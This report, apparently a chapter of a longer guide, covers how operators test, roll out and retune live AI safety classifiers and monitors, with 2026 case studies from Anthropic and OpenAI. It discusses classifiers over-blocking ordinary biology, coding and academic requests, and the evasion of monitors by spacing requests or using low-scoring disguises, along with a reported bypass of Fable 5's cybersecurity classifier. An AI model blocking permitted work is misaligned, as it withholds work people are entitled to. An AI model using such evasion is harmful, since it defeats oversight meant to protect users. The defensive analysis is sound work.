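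Faulkner and colleagues tested a fingerprint that preserves some similarity between texts. They removed personal data, converted each text into 3,072 numbers, kept only each number's sign, and added noise. They then trained models to predict from the fingerprints when a guardrail was wrong. The fingerprints protected privacy but removed most of the information needed to find errors. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the model that used fingerprints found 29% of the wrong decisions, while GPT-5.4 found 67% when it could read the text. Across three guardrails, predictions from fingerprints ranged from 0.5 percentage points less accurate to 3.1 points more accurate than assuming every decision was right.

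Short retention limits how much a thief could take. An operator might delete the text after 30 days and keep the other fields for a year to compare versions. But if someone discovers an attack on day 40, engineers can no longer run the original text through a new detector.

Sampling reduces the amount of text stored in the first place. The invented assistant could keep the text of all 10,940 blocked requests a day and the 20,030 allowed ones from the earlier review sample, together about 3% of traffic. That is enough to handle appeals and estimate misses, but it does not help with attacks spread over many requests. If an attacker sends 20 requests that all score below 0.1, the sample has an 85% chance of containing none of them.

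### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models in June 2026 because it needed to compare requests over time. It began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, which many companies in regulated industries found difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposed keeping the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. A public beta opened on 23 November 2026.

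Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the 30-day requirement remains and that Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case for the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that these cases contain no prompts or answers. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* reports that they list harm categories, each case's status and the identifiers of flagged transcripts. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the conversations.

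A Safety Case therefore works like a decision record without the conversation text, which the customer has to find elsewhere. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored safety data is in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. If so, a customer without its own log might receive an identifier but be unable to read the conversation. Exame adds that the system does not automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or managed agent sessions.

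The arrangement also requires customers to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). The article adds that Anthropic had not said how long a period its monitoring covers. If the period is short, an attacker could avoid detection by spacing requests widely enough. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate either, so customers can't estimate how many reviewers they need.

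OpenAI is developing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which sends the company a signal about the type of activity but not the conversation. Customers can share details if they want to appeal. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August 2026 that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives.

Both designs make detectors harder to improve. Anthropic's staff cannot read the flagged conversations, and Anthropic does not train its classifiers on them, so it depends on customers to report which flags were wrong. If a customer closes false alarms without reporting them, its data stays private, but Anthropic has no evidence that its detector needs correcting.

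## Testing and releasing a change to a live control

Once engineers know that a control made a mistake, they can change the detector, the threshold or the policy. The change may correct that mistake but cause others. If engineers released a bad version to every user of the invented assistant, it would handle about 42,000 requests an hour. They therefore test a change in stages, and only the later stages affect users.

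Suppose reviewers find that about 2,000 of the assistant's 9,990 daily false blocks are ordinary business messages such as "Please disregard my last email". The operator should first write down this error, a target, and limits on what may get worse. The target might be fewer than 500 such blocks a day, with no drop in the share of known attacks caught and no rise in false blocks for any large group of users. Without those limits, an engineer could meet the target by raising the threshold until the complaints stopped. The operator then retrains the detector and takes the new version through these stages:

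| Stage | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored traffic | Which past decisions would change | What users would have done next |
| Fixed regression tests | Whether old mistakes have returned | Mistakes nobody has thought of |
| Shadow run | Flag rate and failures on current traffic | How people rephrase, appeal or give up after a block |
| Enforcement for 1% of users | Reactions to real blocks | A small rise in rare misses |
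| Wider enforcement | Rarer errors and delay under full load | How the old version would have done, once everyone has switched |

In a replay, engineers run stored requests through the new version with its tools disconnected, so it can't send emails. If the operator has stored only blocked requests, the replay shows which false blocks would disappear, but not which harmless requests the new version would start to block.

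Regression tests run the control on a set of cases whose correct action is known. The control must block the email in record 4821, allow the "disregard" message, and block an outside email that has no score. Engineers add a case after every confirmed mistake. If they keep adjusting the detector until it passes every case, the result is weak evidence of how it will handle new requests, so they should keep some cases hidden until the release.

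In a shadow run like Anthropic's, the old version still makes the decisions, so the new version's log can overstate how many blocks it would make if enforced. Someone who asks a question on a flagged subject and then sends five follow-ups adds six flags to the log, but might have given up after the first block if the new version were enforced. Attackers also have no reason to adapt to the new version while it isn't blocking them.

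AWS describes another overcount in its web firewall, which filters requests to websites. A rule in log-only mode doesn't end the inspection of a request, so later rules can match the same request. If five rules each matched the same 10,000 requests, the log would contain 50,000 matches, although only 10,000 requests would be blocked if the rules were enforced.

AWS's *Operationalizing*, a guide to the same firewall, suggests collecting one to two weeks of logs from real traffic and advises against relying on logs from a test environment alone. Operators then switch rules to blocking, starting with those that matched nothing or only obvious attacks. AWS advises switching one rule at a time. The same order would suit a language model's controls. But a rule that matched nothing may be broken, so engineers should also test it on an attack it is meant to catch. Two weeks of logs may also miss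 the end of the month, when an accounts department sends most of its invoices.

### Comparing two versions on the same requests

Engineers can compare the two versions by running both on the same random sample of 100,000 stored requests.

| | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 894 | 200 | 1,094 |
| Old version passes | 200 | 98,706 | 98,906 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

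Both versions flag 1.09% of requests, so a dashboard with only the flag rate would show no change. The versions agree on 99,600 requests, so those can't show which version is better. Reviewers can read the other 400 in less than seven hours at a minute each. They find that nearly all of the 200 requests flagged only by the old version are harmless business messages, so the new version has fixed the original error.

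McNemar's test measures whether the disagreements lean to one side by more than chance would explain. If neither version were more likely to flag, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With b for the requests that only the old version flags and c for those that only the new one flags:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two versions were equally likely to flag, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The value is zero for the whole sample, but the result is very different when engineers separate the users.

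| Group | Requests | Old flag rate | New flag rate | Only old flags | Only new flags | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | 5,000 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 20 | 120 | 71.4 |
| Everyone else | 95,000 | 1.05% | 0.94% | 180 | 80 | 38.5 |
| All users | 100,000 | 1.09% | 1.09% | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The new version flags requests from security engineers twice as often, and those from everyone else slightly less often. The test can't show whether the extra flags are mistakes or correctly caught attacks, but reviewers find that 118 of the 120 requests are harmless.

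The test assumes that the disagreements are independent. If two engineers with the same template sent most of the 120 requests, the result would describe those two people rather than the group. Counting at most one disagreement per user avoids this. An operator who tests 20 groups should expect about one to exceed 3.84 by chance, and could require a value above 9.1 instead. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

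Live traffic contains too few attacks to compare misses in the same way, only about 100 in 100,000 requests. Engineers can use a fixed set of 1,000 known attacks instead. Suppose the old version catches 950 and the new one 932, with 30 caught only by the old version and 12 only by the new one. The value is 18² / 42 = 7.7, which is good evidence that the new version is worse on this set. The same totals from two separate sets of attacks would not have reached the 5% level, because differences between the attacks would have added noise. The 38 attacks that both versions miss don't help engineers choose between the versions, but the operator still has to deal with them.

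The new version has met its target and broken both limits, so it goes back to the engineers before it has blocked anyone.

### Log-only modes in three products

An operator who buys a control can do a shadow run only if the product can report a detection without acting on it. Amazon Bedrock has offered this since April 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) announced a detect mode. In this mode, the guardrail leaves the content unchanged and returns its findings in a trace. In an example from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at its highest strength detects violence with low confidence. The filter would have stopped that text if blocking had been on, so an engineer might try a lower strength.

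A low, medium or high label does little to help an operator choose an exact threshold. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that returns a score between 0 and 1 and never blocks. An operator can therefore log the scores once and calculate afterwards what any threshold would have blocked.

Azure's equivalent is called "Annotate only". According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can use it for detectors of prompt attacks and copyrighted material. Using it for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm requires an approval that only "managed customers" can apply for, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new managed customers. Microsoft also doesn't offer the mode for agents. Operators without the approval can still test some changes, because Microsoft can return severity labels even for content that the filter doesn't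 block. For example, an operator who blocks only high-severity content can count how much more a medium threshold would block.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which severity thresholds are stricter. *Configure content filters* describes blocking from low severity upwards as the strictest setting, while the Foundry overview labels the same setting "least restrictive". A third page advises customers to start with a strict configuration by using "higher severity thresholds", which would block the least. An engineer should test a few prompts of known severity before changing the threshold.

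Google's Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers, has an "Inspect only" mode. The setup command in Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* turns this mode on by default, but templates made in the web console block by default, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. A company that ran the command and changed nothing else would have no protection, and could see the results only after turning on logging. The logging option described in Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* stores all prompts and answers, which creates the kind of sensitive collection the previous section warned about.

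The platform also fails open if Model Armor is unreachable or returns an error. An outage could then look like a day with no attacks, so the operator should compare the number of requests screened with the number received.

### Enforcing for a small share of users

Microsoft lets an application choose a guardrail for each request, and Google lets it choose a template. An application could use either to put 1% of users on a new version. It should assign users rather than individual requests, because otherwise a blocked user who tried again would have a 99% chance of getting the old version. Another 1% of users stay on the old version as a comparison group, so that a holiday or a wave of attacks affects both groups.

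Each group sends 10,000 requests a day and has about 100 false blocks. If the new version's false-positive rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, its group would have about 50 more false blocks a day, and the operator would probably notice within a day. But each group sends only ten harmful requests a day, so a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 85% would add one miss a day, which would almost certainly go unnoticed. The fixed set of attacks therefore remains the main test for misses.

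The same fall in the block rate can have several causes, so it is not necessarily good news. In each of the last three rows below, blocks across the whole assistant drop from 10,940 to 10,440 a day.

| Situation | Correct blocks | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 950 | 9,990 | 50 |
| The detector makes fewer false alarms | 950 | 9,490 | 50 |
| The detector misses more attacks | 450 | 9,990 | 550 |
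| Attackers send about half as many requests | 450 | 9,990 | 24 |

Even if the detector caught no attacks, blocks would fall by only 8.7%. The operator therefore has to check the block rate together with reviewed false blocks, results on known attacks, delay, failures and appeals. The following rules are examples for the 1% stage.

| Measure | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Blocks in a day | Switch back if the new group has at least 45 more than the comparison group; pause and review if it has at least 45 fewer |
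| Reviewed false blocks, by type of user | Switch back if the rate for any large group is more than double that in the comparison group |
| Known attacks, rerun daily | Switch back if the new version catches at least 1 percentage point fewer than the old one |
| Harmful tool actions | Switch back after one confirmed case that the old version would have stopped |
| 99th-percentile delay | Switch back if it stays above 500 ms for ten minutes |
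| Missing scores | Switch back if more than 0.5% of requests have none for ten minutes |
| Upheld appeals and abandoned sessions | Pause if either is a quarter higher than in the comparison group over a week |

The figure of 45 allows for chance differences between the groups. Each group should have about 109 blocks a day, so the difference has a standard deviation of about √218, or 15, and 45 is three times that. If a few users account for many of the blocks, chance differences will be larger. The operator can measure them beforehand by comparing two groups that both use the old version.

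The operator also has to set the rules before the rollout and allow for repeated checks. If each daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has about a 51% chance of triggering at least one in two weeks. With the rule of 45, the chance of wrongly switching back is about 2%. If no rule triggers, the operator can widen enforcement to 10% of users, then half, then all, staying at each stage for at least a full working week.

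Switching back has to restore the detector, threshold and policy together. Bedrock makes this easier by saving numbered snapshots of a guardrail's settings, and an application can switch between them, according to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*. Engineers should practise the switch during the 1% stage and time it. Changes to Model Armor's project-wide settings take a few minutes. During a five-minute switch, a bad version would handle about 3,500 more of the assistant's requests after a full release, but about 35 at the 1% stage. Engineers should widen the release of changes to checks on irreversible actions last.

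### Drift in traffic, model and detector

A control's results can also get worse when the operator has changed nothing. One cause is drift in the traffic, such as when a company hires a new team or attackers find new wording. If security engineers' share of the assistant's requests rose from 5% to 10%, the old detector would flag about 480 more requests a day.

The protected model can change too. A new version may write longer answers or use a different style, which affects output checks. An activation probe is especially vulnerable because it was trained on one model's internal states, so engineers have to retest it after every model update and probably retrain it. A more capable model may also do more harm when the control misses something. In that case, the threshold should be lower even if the detector works as well as before.

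A detector run by another company may change on that company's schedule. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists version 3 of the filters, released on 20 July 2026, as more accurate on harmful content, with fewer false positives. According to the *Model Armor release notes*, version 3 became the "Stable" version in most regions on 18 September, and templates set to "Stable" upgraded automatically. Customers had about 60 days before then to test it on their own traffic.

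A customer can instead tie a template to a numbered version, but once that version is outdated, they have 90 days to move to a newer one, according to Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*. Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar choice between a fixed version and the default. A fixed version behaves predictably but doesn't get improvements against new attacks.

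An operator can check what has drifted by running the same few thousand stored requests and answers through the control every day. If their scores change, the detector has changed. If the scores stay the same but the live flag rate moves, the traffic or the protected model has changed. To help tell which, the operator can have the current model answer the stored requests again.

### Learning from what the control missed

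Operators often retrain a detector on cases that reviewers have labelled. If reviewers see only flagged requests, the labels leave out every attack that the detector missed. Suppose attackers discover a disguise that scores below 0.1 and use it 20 times a day. None of these requests reaches a reviewer. Each day's labels cover 9,990 false alarms and 950 attacks of familiar kinds, so retraining makes the detector better at allowing harmless requests that resemble attacks but doesn't help it recognize the disguise. The old detector's detection rate on these labels would be 100%, because they include only requests that it flagged.

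Using every allowed request as a harmless training example is even worse, because each missed attack then trains the detector to allow attacks disguised the same way.

A small random sample of allowed requests corrects this. In the sample used earlier to estimate misses, reviewers read one in 120 of the lowest-scoring requests, so they would find about five of the 600 disguised attacks in a month. Five examples are too few to train on, but they are enough to show that the disguise exists. Engineers can then search the stored traffic for similar requests and write variations of their own. They should keep some of these out of the training data to test whether the next version detects the disguise or has only memorised the examples.

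### Exceptions with owners and expiry dates

Adding an exception is often quicker than building a new detector. The operator might exempt the security team from the jailbreak check, or approve email to one supplier's address. AWS's *Testing and tuning* warns that switching a firewall rule to log-only mode to fix a false block also lets in the attacks that the rule used to stop. The alternative is to put an allowlist rule before it, but a request that matches the allowlist rule skips all the later rules. The security team's exemption should therefore skip only the jailbreak check and leave the checks on personal data and outgoing email in place.

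AWS's firewall guide recommends making simple exceptions quickly, instead of perfecting each exception first, so that more rules can start blocking. This is reasonable as long as someone comes back to narrow the exceptions. Each one needs a named owner, a reason and an expiry date, after which the control blocks again unless the owner renews the exception. If engineers add five exceptions a week and none expire, there will be 260 after a year. With a 90-day limit and no renewals, the number levels off at about 64.

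Old exceptions are dangerous because the reason for them can disappear. If a supplier closes and its web domain lapses, a stranger can register the domain and receive invoices at an address the control still allows. The detector should keep scoring exempted requests without blocking them, so the owner can check how often people used the exception and what the control would have stopped. If nobody has needed the exception for 90 days, the owner can let it expire.

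## How Anthropic and OpenAI retuned live classifiers in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both changed classifiers that were already acting on users' requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with deliberately broad blocking, tightened its cybersecurity classifier after a reported bypass, and later narrowed its biology classifier. OpenAI sent suspicious requests in Codex, its coding agent, to a weaker model, and developers complained that ordinary work triggered the switch. Neither company's announcements give rates of false blocks and misses before and after a change, so it is hard to tell whether the controls got better.

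### Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was available only to selected partners. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice.

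The biology classifier was much broader than earlier ones, which had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic now sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its newer models could do more scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

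For cybersecurity, Anthropic used a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also helps against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier's boundary, so with a wide margin they reach content that is probably harmless. The cost rule from earlier leaves out this benefit because it treats each request separately and doesn't account for attackers who search for weak points.

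Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so programmers and lawyers would have had to wait because of a problem in biology. The quicker release disadvantaged biologists, who nominally had the new model but received most of their answers from the old one.

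Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a per-session flag rate, so it includes correct flags as well as false positives. If the safeguards triggered in 5% of the invented assistant's 50,000 daily sessions, 2,500 sessions would include a fallback. With 20 requests per session, each equally likely to trigger a fallback, about 0.26% of requests would do so. In practice, the fallbacks would cluster among users such as biology students.

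### An anonymous test of 120 questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated study by an unknown author, measured how often the classifiers blocked ordinary academic questions. It was online by 11 June, two days after the launch. The author gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 in each of eight subjects, from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

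| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| High-school biology | 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Virology | 11 |
| Computer security | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The block is hard to defend based on the question's content, but it fits Anthropic's stated policy of sending most biology questions to the weaker model.

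The 36% depends on the author's choice of subjects, and more philosophy questions would have lowered it. The author expected the classifiers to flag virology but still counted the 11 virology blocks as false positives. Without virology, the rate is 32 in 105, or 30%. For high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine together, it is 32 in 45, or 71%, probably the most useful figure in the study. That rate is consistent with Anthropic's figure of fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions. If 4% of sessions included one such question and 71% of those questions triggered a fallback, they would cause fallbacks in only 2.8% of sessions.

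The results for single subjects are less reliable. The study emphasises that the classifiers blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with only 15 questions per subject, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The study also used the first 15 questions in each subject, not a random sample. The classifiers blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions, but the true block rate could still be almost 20%. Those questions also tested concepts, whereas Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier was more likely to react to requests for working code.

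The study's unknown authorship matters less than it would if the results depended on personal judgment. A program counted the blocks, the study describes its scripts and data, and the Opus results make it unlikely that the test setup caused the blocks. But the study describes the classifiers only as they were in June, before two major changes. It also counted error messages in Claude Code, whereas someone using the chat application would normally have received an answer from Opus 4.8. For a developer running several agents, an error could be worse than a fallback because one error can stop the whole job.

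### The reported bypass and the July classifier

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

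Anthropic says the bypass revealed no abilities unique to its newest models. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the bypass gave the researchers access to routine defensive work within the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also says US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of their view.

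The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

The 99% applies only to one known technique, not to attacks in general. The added false alarms affect coding, a very common use of the model. If 30% of the invented assistant's requests involved coding and a similar change wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of them, it would cause about 1,500 more false alarms a day. Anthropic reported the benefit against that technique but not how many more false alarms the change caused.

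The change is also hard to justify by direct harm alone, because a miss of this kind adds little danger if much weaker models provide the same help. But this bypass had led to a 19-day suspension of the model. An operator that could lose a whole product over one miss has a strong incentive to block behaviour it considers harmless, although Anthropic does not give this reason for the change.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale could help developers and governments decide whether a jailbreak requires a new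 classifier or can wait for the next planned update.

### The August biology update

In early August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which is trained on data based on a written set of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. Staff rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then updated the training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful research and dual-use research, which can serve either beneficial or harmful purposes.

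Retraining a classifier can separate a question about giraffes from one about modifying a virus even if both used to get the same score, which changing the threshold can't do. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving towards dual-use content, and the company says the classifier also got better at telling harmless and dual-use questions apart.

In Anthropic's own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users can expect far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (Opus 5 as of the update), so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

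Anthropic published no miss rate with the 85% reduction, so it is unclear whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 900 on harmless questions and 100 on questions it was right to flag. An 85% cut leaves 150, which could be all 100 correct flags and 50 false ones, or 15 correct flags and 135 false ones. In the second case, the new classifier would miss 85 requests a day that the old one caught. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" flags dangerous content, which makes the second case less likely, but comparing both classifiers' detection rates on the same test set would show whether the new one misses more.

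The figure also comes without a starting rate. An 85% reduction from a very high false-positive rate could still leave more false alarms than most operators would accept. Anthropic gives only a result from testing, which doesn't show how users reacted. Biologists who had given up on Fable 5 may have returned with new questions, some of which would trigger the classifier.

Later information suggests that cybersecurity became the less precise area. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that its false-positive rates in September were lowest for biology, distillation and a fourth area, frontier language model development. It tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine cybersecurity tasks.

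According to the same page, Anthropic charges for requests that the classifiers in those three areas block before any output. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it does not apply to cybersecurity blocks at that stage. A biology student may therefore pay for a false block, though Anthropic considers such errors relatively rare. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. For developers who use the API, switching is off by default, and they must set up fallbacks themselves. Otherwise a blocked request returns a success code with a stop reason, which a program that checks only for errors could miss.

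### Rerouting in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI had faced a similar problem four months before Fable 5's launch. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

OpenAI monitored conversations with a cascade. A fast classifier flagged content about cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A reasoning model then judged whether the flagged content involved harmful actions or high-risk dual-use work. OpenAI tested this second stage on difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version.

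| Content | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63% of the flagged prompts and 76% of the flagged responses were false alarms. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content. The rates may be quite different in live traffic, where most cases are easier but harmful ones are much rarer.

The monitor also failed to flag more than a fifth of the prompts it should have caught in this test. In one red-team exercise, participants confirmed 132 misses, and in another they found six jailbreaks that worked on all six test requests. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked across a range of requests, given repeated attempts. A control that raises many false alarms can therefore still miss many of the prompts it should flag. OpenAI adds that false alarms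 can delay the detection of real attackers because they give reviewers more cases to read.

OpenAI sent some flagged traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. It expected this rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic, but the early checks often applied to whole accounts. A false flag could therefore affect a developer's later, unrelated requests. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

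Some users found out about the switch only by investigating. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, a paying customer noticed on 12 February that Codex had become slower and behaved differently, and found in the logs that GPT-5.2 was answering. The customer later reported the same problem despite having verified their identity with OpenAI. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, another user accused the company of taking back access through false cybersecurity flags. OpenAI's documentation describes a rerouting notice that appeared first in a test version of its command-line tool and was due in the other versions within days.

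Some users said that a bug had caused the February flags and that OpenAI had since fixed it. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges false positives but does not mention a bug, so the cause remains uncertain. The cause matters because fixing a bug need not let more attacks through, while loosening a classifier probably would.

Complaints continued after February. The blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes an April report from a developer whose account was flagged during routine work on a user interface. OpenAI staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. Such reports show that false flags happened, but they don't show how often.

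### The Guardian rollback

In July, Codex users reportedly had trouble with a different control, an automatic reviewer called Guardian. It checks actions that the agent cannot take within its sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally runs commands. OpenAI designed it to stop actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations or causing irreversible damage. Its written policy is in the public Codex repository, and companies can customise it.

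*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, another post on the same blog, says that OpenAI changed the reviewer's prompt in version 0.144.0 of the command-line tool on 9 July, and that Guardian then treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. According to the release note it quotes, dated 13 July, version 0.144.2 restored the old policy, request format and tool behaviour "after rolling back a prompting regression".

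The evidence for this account is thin. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms the date of the first version but does not mention Guardian. If the blog quotes the release note accurately, OpenAI withdrew a faulty prompt within four days. But a "prompting regression" could mean more false blocks, more misses or some other fault, so only the blog supports the claim about blocked uploads.

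A few new words in the prompt can affect every decision the reviewer makes, so a prompt change needs the same staged release as a new detector.

### Verified access or a new threshold for everyone

Both companies also offer verified access, which relaxes some restrictions for approved users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for it with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a developer who wants to fix the vulnerabilities or an attacker who wants to exploit them. Anthropic gives a similar example from biology, the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

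| Programme | Who can apply or take part | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals who verify their identity, and companies | Continued access to advanced models for high-risk defensive work |
| OpenAI's invite-only tier | Security researchers and teams | More capable or permissive models |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Users doing legitimate defensive work | Help for users whose work the cybersecurity safeguards on Opus block |
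| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Mythos 5 with cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |

Verification adds information that the text of a request does not contain. Suppose one in 1,000 requests from ordinary users is harmful, but one in 10,000 from verified security staff. If a request has a 2% chance of being harmful when an ordinary user sends it, the same words then have about a 0.2% chance when a verified engineer sends them. At the earlier threshold of 0.5%, the control would block the user's request and allow the engineer's. Without verification, the operator would have to raise the threshold above 2% for everyone, including attackers, to allow the engineer's request.

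Verified access does little for most people whose requests are wrongly blocked. A student with a question about natural selection has no professional status to prove, and a developer working on a user interface has no reason to apply to a security programme. These users need a more accurate classifier, which Anthropic's August update was meant to provide. Verification is more useful for virologists and penetration testers, whose legitimate work looks dangerous even to an expert who reads only the request.

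Identity verification can also fail. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* lists a user's report that false flags had blocked the verification process itself. Independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than employees of large companies. OpenAI warns in its system card that attackers might pass the identity check and that banned users might return under new names. It therefore continues to monitor verified users and can withdraw their access if they repeatedly seek help with harmful actions.
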